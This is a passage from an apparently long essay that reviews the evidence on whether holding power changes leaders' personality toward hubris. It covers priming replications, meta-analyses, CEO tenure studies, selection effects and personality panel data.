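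Kipnis's experiment was far too short to test whether long-held power changes personality. Students who tried more often to influence a worker rated that worker lower, but they may have intervened more because they already had a low opinion of the person. The students with power thought less of others, which resembles a little of the contempt in hubris syndrome. They showed none of the grandiosity, since Kipnis found no difference in self-esteem between them and the students without power.

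MacLellan could find no replication of this experiment, so he ran a small pilot. Seven students used email to supervise two fictitious workers who were supposedly solving Sudoku puzzles. Three of the students openly wondered whether the workers were real. Four of the seven students could raise pay by two dollars, threaten to cut it by two dollars, or fire someone. He counted only two uses of power across 28 emails and suggested that managers had become less willing to use it since 1972.

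His own results don't support that conclusion, because he counted only punishments. Each of the four students who could give raises offered one, which Kipnis had counted as a use of power. The pilot also had only seven participants, too few to show much about their attitudes to the workers.

### Remembering what power felt like

Kipnis's method takes time and requires a convincing story, so later researchers looked for something quicker. In the most popular method, a form of power priming, some people spend a few minutes writing about a time they had power over someone. Others write about a time someone had power over them, or about an ordinary event. The researchers then compare how the groups perform on a task.

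The best-known of these experiments are in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, which Adam Galinsky and three colleagues published in 2006. In one, people wrote about either having or lacking power, then drew a capital E on their own forehead. About 33 per cent of those who had written about having power drew the E so that it looked right to themselves but backwards to everyone else, compared with 12 per cent of those who had written about lacking it. In other experiments, the high-power group took less account of the fact that other people lacked information they had themselves. If these effects are real, they could help explain how leaders lose touch with the people around them.

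Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated one of the experiments about knowledge as part of Many Labs 3, in which about 20 research groups ran the same studies. In the original experiment, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.77 standard deviations (*d* = 0.77). The standard deviation measures the spread of scores, and a difference this large means that the average person in one group scores higher than about 78 per cent of the other group. Many Labs 3 tested 2,969 people and found a *d* of 0.03, with a plausible range from −0.04 to 0.10. Only about one site in 20 found a significant effect, roughly what chance would produce if power had no effect.

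The forehead experiment hasn't replicated well either. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tried to replicate it in person and with online samples in the United States and Britain. Only the American online sample showed a difference in the expected direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 means no effect, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 1.33. The original percentages correspond to an odds ratio of about 3.6, or 0.28 with the groups compared the other way round. Both figures are well outside that range.

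Small samples probably explain much of the difference. With 20 people in each group, a result reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only if *d* is at least 0.64. If the true effect is 0.2 and journals mostly publish significant results, most published estimates from studies of that size will be more than three times too large. Researchers would need almost 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2.

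Other power effects have also shrunk in larger studies. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* (Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues, 2015) tested a claim that feeling powerful improves golf putting and darts. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* (Mayiwar and Lai, 2019) repeated an experiment comparing power over others with freedom from their power.

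| Claim | Original result | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful people forget that others lack their knowledge | *d* = 0.77 | *d* = 0.03, with 2,969 people |
| Powerful people draw the E to face themselves | 33% against 12% | Odds ratio 0.85 (range 0.55 to 1.33) |
| Feeling powerful improves golf and darts | *d* = 0.71 and 0.73 | *d* = 0.09, with 603 people |
| Both kinds of power increase approach | Supported, with 113 people | No effect on approach, with 295 people |

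The last of these results is in dispute. In *Social and Personal Power*, a reply to Mayiwar and Lai, the original researchers attribute the missing effect on approach to a change in the instructions. They also point out that the replication again found less stereotyping among people who recalled power over others than among those who recalled personal freedom. Mayiwar and Lai accept that the stereotyping difference appeared again, but neither of these groups of participants differed significantly from people who recalled neither kind of power.

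These replications cast doubt on the method, though putting itself is not a measure of hubris. In some of them, people did not even feel more powerful. In Cusack's first experiment, independent raters could easily tell which essays were about power, scoring them 5.4 out of 8 on average against 1.3 for the others. But when the writers rated how much in charge they had felt during the event, those who had written about giving orders averaged 3.5 out of 5, and those who had written about yesterday's chat with a friend averaged 3.3. The gap was wider in a second experiment, but there was still no statistically significant improvement in the powerful group's putting.

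Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell, in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, tested an idea much closer to hubris, that powerful people care less about what others think of them. They preregistered three studies, recording their predictions and methods in advance. In the first two, neither the recall task nor a word-based priming task changed people's sense of power, so those studies couldn't test the idea. In the third, a modified recall task did make people feel more powerful, but they cared about their reputations as much as before, which is evidence against the prediction.

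Supporters of the method suggest that it sometimes fails because people who struggle to remember having power may finish the task feeling weak. People judge themselves partly by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people who had to list 12 occasions when they were assertive rated themselves less assertive than people who listed six, because the last few were hard to recall. This explanation may well be right, but it means that the task can push different people in opposite directions, which makes the positive results harder to trust too.

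People may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and act accordingly. Someone who writes an essay about being powerful and is then asked how willing they are to take risks can easily see the connection. *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects* (Khademi, 2020) addressed this problem in an online study of 1,632 people. Some recalled having power and others received real control over resources. The study measured risk-taking both by asking people about it and by letting them bet. If an effect appears only after an essay and only in what people say about themselves, power probably didn't cause it.

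Priming research in general has replicated poorly. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues collected 70 close replications of experiments in which a subtle cue supposedly changed social behaviour. Only 17 per cent found a significant effect in the original direction, and the best predictor of success was having one of the original researchers take part.

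### What the newer meta-analyses add

*The approach-inhibition theory of power (2025)*, by a team under the management researcher Tyler Sabey, is the largest meta-analysis on this subject. It combines results from 813 samples, totalling 269,534 people, to estimate average effects. The team concludes that the evidence supports Keltner's theory well. Power had stronger links with approach than with inhibition, and it seemed to influence behaviour mainly through people's feelings.

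A theory can look strong overall even when some of its most famous experiments have failed. One reason is that a meta-analysis is only as good as the studies in it. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a critique of priming research in general, argues that if researchers publish only their successes, the average of the published results will be too high however many there are. Another reason is that the literature includes surveys as well as experiments. Bold, cheerful people may feel powerful because of their temperament, and this would appear in a survey as a link between power and approach.

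*The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) separates studies of people's actual positions, such as rank in a company, from studies of how powerful people felt, which lets readers compare real power with felt power. The second group includes studies that used priming or role play.

| | Samples | People | Correlation with approach behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual position | 39 | 12,599 | 0.09 |
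| Felt power | 154 | 35,952 | 0.19 |

Both correlations are small. If we picked two people at random, the one with the higher position would show more approach behaviour about 53 per cent of the time, and the one who felt more powerful would do so about 56 per cent of the time. People in higher positions also showed slightly more inhibition, not less, although only five samples addressed this. These findings are a reason for caution in applying laboratory results to leaders, because most of the evidence concerns feeling powerful, while the syndrome is supposed to come from actually holding power.

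"Approach behaviour" is also a broad category. Wei and Jiao's list includes aggression, lying and corruption, but also innovation, cooperation, seeking advice, accepting suggestions and taking another person's perspective. A leader who scored high might therefore be listening to more people than before. The correlation was 0.11 for the harmful kinds of approach and 0.18 for the benign kinds, though the two were much closer after Wei and Jiao corrected for measurement error.

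Sabey's comparison of power to caffeine may explain this mixture. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), he says that power "enhances or ignites what would normally be there", which is closer to unmasking than to acquired change. His team linked power to helping others and speaking up, as well as to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. He recommends choosing and training people carefully before giving them power, as unmasking would suggest.

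Some experiments support him. In one that MacLellan describes, researchers measured whether students approached relationships mainly as exchanges or felt responsible for other people's welfare, then let them divide work between themselves and people who were absent. The exchange-minded students gave more to the others, while the responsible ones took more themselves. In another pair of experiments, participants thought of reasons for or against cheating and then took a powerful or powerless role. Power made participants cheat more if they had thought of reasons for cheating, and less if they had thought of reasons against it.

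If power affects different people in opposite ways, its average effect may be close to zero. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, analysed experiments on whether a temporary sense of power makes people more or less helpful. In one of their models, based on 105 results, the average effect was −0.09, with a plausible range from −0.28 to 0.10. That could mean that power doesn't affect helpfulness, or that it makes kind people kinder and selfish people more selfish.

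### Power and advice

Few of these experiments measured anything on Owen and Davidson's list. Research on advice comes closer, because contempt for advice is part of feature 7. In a typical experiment, people estimate a quantity, hear someone else's estimate, and then give a final answer. The researchers calculate how much weight the advice received:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

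Someone who first guesses 100, is advised that the answer is 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. The scale runs from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it completely. Most people give advice too little weight even when they have no power, so researchers have to show that power lowers the weight further.

Kelly See and three colleagues reported four studies in *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (2011). In a survey of working professionals, those with more power took less advice, according to their co-workers. These reports are useful because they describe behavior in real jobs, but they can't rule out that people who take less advice are more likely to gain power. Two experiments that assigned power found the same pattern, and the fourth study found that powerful people's final answers were also less accurate. Confidence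 seemed to explain much of the effect, because people who felt powerful were surer of their first guess and saw less reason to change it.

In *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (2012), Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick tested whether powerful people listen to experts. People with little or moderate power gave more weight to advice from experts than from novices, but people who felt powerful discounted both about equally. The researchers attributed this partly to competitiveness, as if taking an expert's advice meant losing to the expert. When they encouraged powerful people to feel cooperative towards their advisers, experts regained their influence.

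An independent replication of the advice experiments would be especially valuable. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which she denies. That finding does not show that anything is wrong with the advice experiments. However, they were also done before most psychologists preregistered their studies or used large samples.

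Taken at face value, the two papers describe something milder than contempt. A participant who moves 20 per cent of the way towards an adviser's estimate instead of 30 per cent gives the advice less weight but does not dismiss the adviser. There is also evidence that power need not have this effect. De Wit and colleagues reported in 2017 that whether power holders take advice depends on whether they see their power as an opportunity or as a responsibility. In an older experiment, people playing professors remembered more of an email exchange than people playing students did, perhaps because they felt responsible for how it went.

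### Power over other people's money

Recalling power has no consequences for anyone, but in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and three colleagues gave people real control over money. Some participants became leaders and decided how much they and their followers would earn. They could choose an option that was good for the group, or one that earned them more but reduced the group's total earnings. The researchers varied power by changing how many followers a leader had and how many options the leader could choose from.

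In the first study, with 478 people, leaders with more followers or more options chose selfishly more often. The second study followed 240 people over repeated decisions and also measured their personalities and hormones. Leaders who scored higher on honesty behaved better at the start, but power made them more corrupt too.

This is the best laboratory evidence for acquired change. If power only brought out existing traits, honest leaders should have stayed honest or become more so. But a simpler explanation is that power gave leaders more to gain by taking money, and people may give in to a larger temptation without any change in character. They might also have learned, round by round, that taking money went unpunished. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could take the power away and see how the former leaders behave in an ordinary sharing game. If they are as fair as they were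 at the beginning, power changed their incentives rather than their character.

Corruption was highest among leaders who were given a lot of power and already had high testosterone before the experiment. This suggests that power affects some people more than others, and that part of the difference exists beforehand. However, the researchers assigned power but only measured testosterone, so something associated with testosterone could be responsible. A sample of 240 people is also small for finding a combined effect of this kind. It would be premature to use a hormone test to choose leaders.

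Taking money from followers isn't hubris either, because none of Owen and Davidson's 14 features is about personal enrichment. A leader could be honest about money and still despise everyone's advice.

### Does power change the brain?

When we watch someone else move, parts of our own motor system become more active, as if we were preparing to make the same movement. Jeremy Hogeveen, Michael Inzlicht and Sukhvinder Obhi measured this response in *Power Changes How the Brain Responds to Others* (2014). A few dozen volunteers wrote about having power, about lacking it, or about something neutral. They then watched a video of a hand squeezing a ball while a magnetic pulse stimulated their motor cortex, and the researchers recorded how strongly the volunteers' hand muscles twitched. The muscles of those who had written about having power responded less than the muscles of those who had written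 about lacking it.

This result doesn't show that power damages the brain or destroys empathy, as journalists have sometimes claimed. A weaker twitch in the hand isn't the same as a lack of concern for others, since a person can mirror somebody's movements without caring about them. The sample was small, and the researchers used the same kind of recall task that has performed so badly in larger studies. Even if the effect is real, it followed a few minutes of writing and presumably vanished soon afterwards, whereas damage would have lasted.

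Owen and Davidson had already speculated in their 2009 paper that hubris syndrome might involve dopamine, serotonin and the frontal lobes. Each suggestion makes some sense, since dopamine helps to drive the pursuit of rewards, serotonin is linked to impulse control, and people with frontal lobe damage can become tactless and reckless. But these chemicals and regions affect so much of what people do that almost any change in behaviour might involve them. Owen and Davidson had no brain scans or chemical measurements from leaders.

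Some of the most relevant evidence comes from a 2002 study in which Drake Morgan and colleagues scanned the brains of 20 male macaques, first while the animals lived alone and again after three months in small groups, where they had sorted themselves into ranks. The availability of dopamine D2 receptors rose in the monkeys that became dominant but not in the subordinate ones. The two sets of monkeys had been similar when they lived alone, so the change seems to have resulted from rank rather than caused it.

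This design includes a measurement from before the animals gained their position, which almost every study of human leaders lacks. The results show that a rise in rank can alter brain chemistry in a healthy primate within months. They do not show that the change leads to anything like hubris. The dominant monkeys were less inclined than the others to give themselves cocaine, which fits poorly with the idea that power makes the brain crave ever more reward.

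Knowing the chemistry would not by itself settle whether power causes the change. If presidents turned out to have unusual dopamine systems, they might have had them since childhood and become ambitious because of them. Any lasting change in personality must also involve some change in the brain, so finding such a change on a scan would not show that hubris syndrome is a brain disease.

### From minutes of power to years of it

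Experiments on power are brief compared with Thatcher's eleven and a half years as prime minister. Participants in a priming experiment write for a few minutes and know that nothing depends on it. One of the longest experiments was the psychologist Philip Zimbardo's simulated prison at Stanford University in 1971, in which healthy students were randomly assigned to be guards or prisoners. Some guards turned abusive, and Zimbardo stopped the experiment after six days instead of the planned two weeks. But it had no comparison group, and the organisers encouraged the guards to be tough, so it is a poor guide to what power does by itself.

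Real power could have much larger effects than anything in a laboratory. Owen thinks leaders change partly because frank advisers leave. That takes years, as does surrounding oneself with flatterers, and no experiment has simulated either. A leader who wins a war against the odds also has a better reason for self-confidence than a participant remembering a job as a shift supervisor. But real power could also have smaller effects. People get used to most things, so the thrill of power may fade, and heads of government have parliaments, courts and newspapers watching them, while participants in experiments are usually anonymous. Results are weaker for actual position than for felt power, which suggests that we shouldn't simply multiply the laboratory effects by years in office.

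An experiment's results may also hold for its participants but not for politicians. Random assignment gives power to ordinary students, most of whom never sought it. People who spend twenty years trying to become prime minister may be more sensitive to power than those students, or they may already be so confident that power adds little.

Small average effects don't rule out the syndrome either. Owen and Davidson thought that only about 11 per cent of leaders developed it. If power made those leaders much more arrogant, by two standard deviations, and didn't change anyone else, the average effect would be only 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the early experiments were too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. Researchers would also find almost the same average if power made everyone slightly bolder, which would be no cause for alarm. To distinguish the two cases, researchers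 should report how many people changed a great deal, as well as the average.

A better study would need to follow people in real positions for several years and assign those positions partly by chance. Universities that rotate the headship of departments could draw lots among willing professors, and cooperatives could choose their chairs the same way. Colleagues would rate how well each candidate listens, once before the draw, every year after it, and again when the term ends. If 11 per cent of the winners changed markedly, compared with 2 per cent of the losers, researchers would need about 115 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The head of a department has much less power than a prime minister, so even a clear result would not fully settle whether power changes national leaders.

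## How to estimate the effect of years in office

No experiment on power has lasted close to ten years, so the evidence about long-held power comes from the records of people who stayed in office. In some of those records, leaders seem to get worse with time. But the people who last ten years aren't a random sample of those who started, and a leader's tenth year differs from the first in many ways besides the experience of power.

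### The claim about eight or ten years

Selten writes that heads of government in office for more than eight or ten years are at "ultra-high risk" of developing hubris syndrome. He says a growing body of evidence supports this but cites none of it. Of the 15 entries in his bibliography, the two closest to a study of years in power are about prime ministers' speech. In the Hungarian study, Orbán's use of "we" did not rise further in his third term.

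Selten's historical examples fit. Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812, more than twelve years after he took power in France. Mao Zedong founded the People's Republic in 1949 and in 1958 launched the Great Leap Forward, which caused a famine that killed at least 15 million people. But Selten chose both men because their decisions ended in catastrophe. It's also unclear when to start counting, since Mao had led the Communist Party for years before 1949. An assessor should choose the starting date before looking at when the trouble began.

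Owen and Davidson gave no number for the effect of years in office. The Psychologist quotes them as linking the syndrome to overwhelming success and to power held "for a period of years and with minimal constraint on the leader", so time is only one of several conditions.

Owen and Davidson's verdicts support Selten less than they first appear to. In the century they covered, only three American presidents or British prime ministers held office for ten years or more: Franklin Roosevelt, Thatcher and Blair. Owen and Davidson judged that Thatcher and Blair had the syndrome, compared with three of all the other leaders. But they dated Blair's onset to about his second year, so his later years in office can't have caused it. Thatcher is the only one of the five whose onset came after eight years.

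"Ultra-high risk" is also ambiguous. If every leader had a 2 per cent chance of developing the syndrome in each year of power, and nobody recovered, about 4 per cent would have it after two years and about 18 per cent after ten. Long-serving leaders would be much more likely to have the syndrome, even though the yearly risk stayed the same. Selten's wording suggests that the yearly risk rises. To show that, a researcher would need to know how many leaders begin each year of office without the syndrome and how many of them develop it during that year.

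The same ambiguity affects a claim in *Szisztematikus szakirodalmi kutatás a hübrisz mint vezetői jelenség témakörében*, a Hungarian review of research on hubristic leadership. Mármarosi and Németh (2024) write that the longer a hubristic leader holds unchecked power, the greater the chance of catastrophe. That would be true even if the leader never got worse, because there are more opportunities for disaster in ten years than in two. They cite no study for the claim, and their search deliberately excluded political and medical journals, where evidence about heads of government would be most likely to appear.

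### How survival can look like change

Suppose 1,000 people become heads of government, 20 per cent of them are hubristic from the start, and nobody's character ever changes. Hubristic leaders win each re-election with probability 0.8, perhaps because voters like their confidence, while the others win with probability 0.5.

| Start of | Hubristic leaders remaining | Other leaders remaining | Hubristic share |
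|---|---|---|---|
| First term | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Second term | 160 | 400 | 29% |
| Third term | 128 | 200 | 39% |
| Fourth term | 102 | 100 | 51% |

With four-year terms, the third term begins after eight years, which is when Selten sees the danger. In this example, selection alone produces almost twice as much hubris among leaders in their ninth year as among new leaders. A researcher who compared the two groups might wrongly conclude that power had caused the difference.

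The researcher can remove the illusion by taking only the leaders who reached a third term and checking how they behaved in their first year. In the example, 39 per cent of them were hubristic then too. If a real group went from 39 per cent in the first year to 55 per cent in the ninth, survival could not explain the rise, because the same people are counted both times. The rise might still exaggerate the danger for a typical new leader, since leaders who became more hubristic may have been more likely to stay in office.

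A real change in personality can also go unnoticed if the leaders who change are more likely to lose office. Owen points out that all four British leaders on his list were forced out by their own MPs. Suppose 20 per cent of first-term leaders are hubristic, and they win each re-election with probability 0.5 while the others win with probability 0.8. By the third term, only 9 per cent of the remaining leaders would be hubristic. Power could therefore be making some leaders more hubristic even if long-serving leaders as a group seemed less hubristic than new ones.

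Following the same leader over time can't alone separate the effect of years in office from the effect of age, because both increase together. The researcher also needs a comparison group of people the same age who never held power.

### Executives who stay

Companies offer far more cases than governments do, and researchers can measure company results every year. Research on chief executives usually starts with a theory that Donald Hambrick and Gregory Fukutomi published in 1991. They proposed that a chief executive learns quickly and experiments at first, then settles on a way of running the company and becomes committed to it. In their account, the executive's power keeps growing, while interest in the job fades and information comes from fewer sources and is more filtered. Roberto (2023), in a blog post on long-serving leaders, quotes their conclusion that the drawbacks of staying eventually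 outweigh the benefits, which come mainly from knowing the job better.

This was a theory of how executives change, without measurements. It doesn't require a change of character, since an executive can be bored and badly informed without being arrogant. Roberto adds that boards may relax their oversight after a few good years. A chief executive might then behave worse in the tenth year because oversight has weakened, as unmasking would predict.

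Around the same time, Danny Miller tested part of the idea in *Stale in the Saddle*, which reported that companies with long-serving chief executives were less likely to have a strategy and structure suited to their environment. The mismatch was greatest in uncertain industries and where a few people owned most of the company, and companies with a poorer match performed worse financially. But Miller compared different executives. Companies with concentrated ownership may keep a founder or relative in the job for decades whatever the results, so the long-serving executives may have been different from the start.

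Limbach, Schmid and Scholz (2015) came closer to comparing executives with their earlier selves. They found that a company's value, and investors' reaction when it announced an acquisition, first improved with the chief executive's tenure and later declined. The pattern remained when they used CEO-firm fixed effects, which remove whatever is constant about a particular executive at a particular company and leave only the changes over time. Changes in share prices after chief executives died suddenly also supported the pattern. The board had not decided to replace these executives, so the price changes reflect what investors thought they were worth.

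Their results suggest that staying too long can be harmful, but the outcome they measured was company value. They attribute the decline to executives who no longer suit the company, have become hard to remove or are reluctant to change. Only the last of these explanations concerns the executive's mind. The point at which the harm outweighed the benefits also varied with how fast the company's environment was changing. If the same is true of governments, there may be no single number of years after which leaders become dangerous.

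A more direct study of executives' thinking points the other way. *Effects of an advancing tenure on CEO cognitive complexity* (2020), by Lorenz Graf-Vlachy, Jonathan Bundy and the same Donald Hambrick, examined 684 chief executives of public companies over their tenures. Their cognitive complexity, which is roughly how many distinctions and connections a person makes when thinking about a subject, increased with time in the job. The researchers attribute this to growing expertise. Hubris should make a leader's view of the world simpler, so the result is evidence against the idea that long tenure usually narrows the mind. It doesn't rule out hubris, because executives who understand their industry better each year may also grow more contemptuous of people who understand it less.

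The effect of years in office is hard to estimate partly because the measure stands for so many things. *CEO tenure*, a review of research on the subject, finds that studies have connected tenure with executives' motivation, power, skills and relationships, and with how outsiders see them. All of these can change at once, so if a company does worse in its chief executive's twelfth year, we can't tell from the length of tenure alone which change was responsible.

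### Success as an alternative to time

Acquisitions provide some of the most concrete evidence of hubris in business, because an arrogant buyer would be expected to overpay. In 1997 Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick examined 106 large acquisitions and the premium each buyer paid over the target's market price. They had no psychological tests of the chief executives, so they used three indirect indicators of hubris: the buyer's recent performance, recent press praise for its chief executive, and how much more the chief executive earned than the next best-paid executive. Premiums were higher where these indicators were higher, especially when the board was weak. The buyers' shareholders lost money on average, and lost more where the indicators and the premium were higher.

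Hayward and Hambrick compared different chief executives, and two of their three indicators concern recent success. A successful company can also afford to pay more for an acquisition, and its managers may have good reasons to think they can improve the business they buy. The study therefore links success to expensive acquisitions, but it can't show that success changed anyone, and it provides little evidence about the effect of time in office. *Entrepreneur Hubris, Organizational Ambidexterity, and Dynamic Capability Construction* lists long-held authority as one source of executive hubris, alongside recent success and media praise. Researchers should measure time in office and success separately, because a chief executive can succeed within two years or serve for ten without doing especially well.

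In 2008 Matthew Billett and Yiming Qian asked whether overconfident chief executives are born or made. They studied successive acquisitions by individual buyers. Investors reacted worse to second and later deals than to first ones. Managers also bought more of their own company's shares before later deals than before first ones, as if they had become more confident. Billett and Qian concluded that executives credit themselves for early successes, including those that owed something to luck, and become overconfident.

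Managers bought those shares with their own money, so the purchases are fairly good evidence of confidence. The decline in investors' reactions is harder to interpret. Billett and Qian found that buyers were more likely to acquire again if their earlier deals had gone well. If half of all first deals pleased investors purely by luck, and only those buyers tried again, every second-time buyer would have had a successful first deal, but only half of the second deals would please investors. The buyers would seem to have got worse although nothing about them had changed. Actual buyers may also have bought the most suitable companies first, and investors who expected further deals may already have allowed for them in the share price.

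Success could change leaders by making them feel safe. The Executive Magazine's *Study of Business Leaders reveals How Performance & Tenure Reshape the CEO Mindset* describes research, also involving Graf-Vlachy, in which chief executives whose companies beat their competitors focused more on growth and less on avoiding losses. Graf-Vlachy's explanation is that they worried less about being dismissed. A leader who has just won a war or a landslide election is in a similar position, which may be why the onset dates in Owen and Davidson's cases are tied more closely to events than to time in office.

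Long tenure and hubris can also both make a leader resist change. Kowalzick's *Hubristic CEOs Avoid Change in Firms' Overarching Trajectories* describes a study of about 1,200 chief executives of large American companies. The more hubristic ones changed their company's strategy less and replaced fewer of their closest colleagues. So when a long-serving executive clings to an old strategy, the cause could be the years in the job or hubris the executive already had at the start. The finding about colleagues also fits poorly with Owen's account, in which leaders gradually lose everyone close to them, although a team may be stable because its members never argue.

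Recent work still relies heavily on individual stories. Magonyi (2026), in *From narcissism to hubristic leadership*, compares Carlos Ghosn (former head of Nissan and Renault), Richard Fuld (last head of Lehman Brothers) and Donald Trump. Magonyi argues that narcissistic traits escalate into hubris when power becomes concentrated and nobody corrects the leader. But Magonyi chose these leaders because each visibly combined success, concentrated authority and weakening controls. Testing the argument would also require leaders who had the same traits and freedom for as long but did not become hubristic.

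### The study of 411 leaders

One study appears to provide the missing evidence. *Too proud to lead* (Laker, Cobb and Trehan, 2021), a business book whose text the University of Reading hosts, describes research that Ben Laker led in 2009 on "hubristic personality change" in 411 leaders from 160 organisations across seven years. By the book's account, researchers visited each organisation four to six times a year, interviewed the leaders and their colleagues, and examined the effects of the leaders' actions up to three years after they left. A study like that could compare leaders with their earlier selves.

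A well-known study of English schools has the same numbers. Tes' *'You can't say only one type of head is truly effective'* (2017) reports that it covered 411 headteachers in 160 secondary academies over seven to nine years from 2007. In *We are rewarding the wrong school leaders*, Hill and Laker, two of the researchers, say they studied the changes these heads made and the effect on their schools, during their tenure and for three years afterwards. They judged the heads largely by exam results and sorted them into types such as "surgeons", whose improvements collapsed after they left, and "architects", whose improvements lasted. They mention no measure of hubris or personality change.

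Laker's later account also suggests that the interest in hubris came after the schools study, which was published in 2016. He told BRINK's *Are Superstars Dangerous to a Company's Health?* that the study left him wondering how widespread hubris syndrome was in business. *Why Modern Executives Are More Susceptible to Hubris Than Ever* (Laker, 2021), an article based on the book, repeats that hubris may develop only as a person rises, but gives no data.

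Even the findings about schools are in doubt. The study had reported that heads' academic subjects predicted their schools' results. Analysts at Education Datalab, a research group, tested this in a wider sample using a national census of school staff and could not replicate it. They called their analysis "quick and dirty". One of the original researchers replied that the analysts had started from the wrong end and promised to publish the study's method soon.

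Unless the personality data are released, the study of 411 leaders can't support the claim that power changes character. Even with those data, it would be a poor test of long tenure. If each of the 160 schools had one head at a time, the 411 heads would have served about 2.7 years each on average over the seven years. Laker told BRINK that the celebrated heads often stayed only two years.

### Heads of government

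Researchers who study governments have mostly measured wars and economies, because they can't give presidents personality tests. In 2001 Christopher Gelpi and Joseph Grieco published a study of military challenges between states from 1918 to 1992. They argued that other countries challenged democracies so often because democratic leaders tend to be new to the job, and rivals expect inexperienced leaders to make concessions. Governments whose leaders had been in office longer were less likely to be challenged.

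Gelpi and Grieco studied who was challenged, not who started disputes, so their result is not evidence about leaders' aggression, though it is sometimes taken that way. It concerns a benefit of experience, or at least of looking experienced. They compared countries and leaders with one another, so long-serving leaders may have been challenged less often partly because they ruled stronger or more stable states. Rivals might also leave a long-serving leader alone because they fear the leader has become reckless, in which case the lack of challenges would not be evidence of good judgement.

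Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden's *The dictator effect* (2015) is closer to what Selten has in mind. They found that long rule went with slower economic growth, most clearly among dictators in young states in Africa and the Near East. Comparing the same country in different years removes some of the permanent differences between countries, but not the effects of events that happened to coincide with a ruler's later years. Many African rulers who took power in the 1960s reached their second decade in power just as commodity prices fell and debts mounted, and growth would have slowed under a new ruler too.

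A dictator's economy can also decline for reasons unrelated to personality. Someone who has ruled for twenty years has had time to give monopolies to friends, fill the courts with loyalists and drive out competent rivals. A calculating ruler might do all of this to stay in power. Evidence of hubris would be different, such as a ruler refusing in year fifteen to read a finance minister's warning that the same ruler would have considered in year three.

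Neither study measured a head of government's personality twice. A researcher could do that with existing records by scoring the minutes of cabinet meetings from each leader's first and last years in office, using only leaders who served at least eight years. The comparison group would be senior ministers of the same age who sat in those cabinets throughout but never led one.

### Managers before and after promotion

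Ordinary managers have much less power than prime ministers, but thousands of them have filled in personality questionnaires before and after promotion. The questionnaires were part of panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly over years. Most of them measure the Big Five, a set of broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability.

*Longitudinal Bidirectional Associations between Personality and Becoming a Leader* (Asselmann, Holst and Specht, 2022) used a German panel that also included questions about risk-taking and self-esteem. *Can Becoming a Leader Change Your Personality?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) used one American and one Australian panel. *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes* (Nieß and Zacher, 2015) studied Australians who moved up into managerial or professional jobs.

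| Study | Comparison | Changes after promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Asselmann and colleagues, Germany | 2,683 new leaders with 33,663 people who did not lead | Less extraverted, less willing to take risks, less conscientious; higher self-esteem |
| Li and colleagues, United States | 90 new supervisors with 161 matched employees | More conscientious (*d* = 0.37) |
| Li and colleagues, Australia | 431 new supervisors with 818 matched employees | More conscientious (*d* = 0.12) |
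| Nieß and Zacher, Australia | People who moved up with matched people who did not | More open to experience (*d* = 0.21) |

The German results show why the timing of the first measurement matters. Because of selection, future leaders were already more extraverted, open, emotionally stable and willing to take risks than other people years before their promotion, and they felt more in control of their lives. As promotion approached, they became still more extraverted, open and willing to take risks, and felt even more in control. Adlershof's *First risk-prone, then self-confident*, an interview with Asselmann, reports that almost all the traits that had risen fell again afterwards. A researcher would therefore conclude that leadership makes people bold if they compared leaders with everyone else, but that it makes them cautious if they compared each leader just before and some years after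 promotion.

The boldness came before the power, which is a problem for a simple version of acquired change. Asselmann suggests that extraverted risk-takers are good at selling themselves and more willing to take charge. They may also have started doing parts of the job before they got the title. Two of the later changes do point towards hubris. Self-esteem rose, and conscientiousness, which includes planning and dependability, fell. But higher self-esteem is far from grandiosity, and risk-taking fell, whereas recklessness should have increased it.

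Li and colleagues found the opposite for conscientiousness. They used propensity score matching, comparing each new supervisor with employees who had been equally likely to be promoted, judging by their age, sex, education, income and earlier personality. The American panel measured personality about every ten years and the Australian one every four. The new supervisors became more organised and dependable than their matches, by enough to put the average supervisor ahead of about 64 per cent of the comparison group in the American study and 55 per cent in the Australian one. None of the other four traits changed reliably, including agreeableness, the trait closest to the opposite of contempt.

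This result could also partly reflect who kept the job. Li and colleagues counted people as new supervisors only if they had been promoted by the second survey and were still supervising at the third. Anyone who was promoted, grew careless and lost the job before the third survey would have been excluded, leaving a more conscientious group. The matching can't correct for this because it used only data from the first survey. The questionnaires were also short and asked people to describe themselves, and a supervisor who has become arrogant is unlikely to report it.

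The two Australian results don't match either: one shows a change only in conscientiousness, the other only in openness. Nieß and Zacher's group included people who moved into professional jobs but may not have managed anyone, so their result may reflect more interesting work rather than power. When effects are this small, the choice of whom to count and which questions to ask can determine which trait seems to change.

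The questionnaires are also limited because the Big Five contain no scale for arrogance. Mármarosi and Németh describe a newer model, HEXACO, which adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility. People who score low on it tend to think themselves important, want high status and break rules for personal gain. A panel that measured this trait before and after promotion would test hubris much better than any of these studies did.

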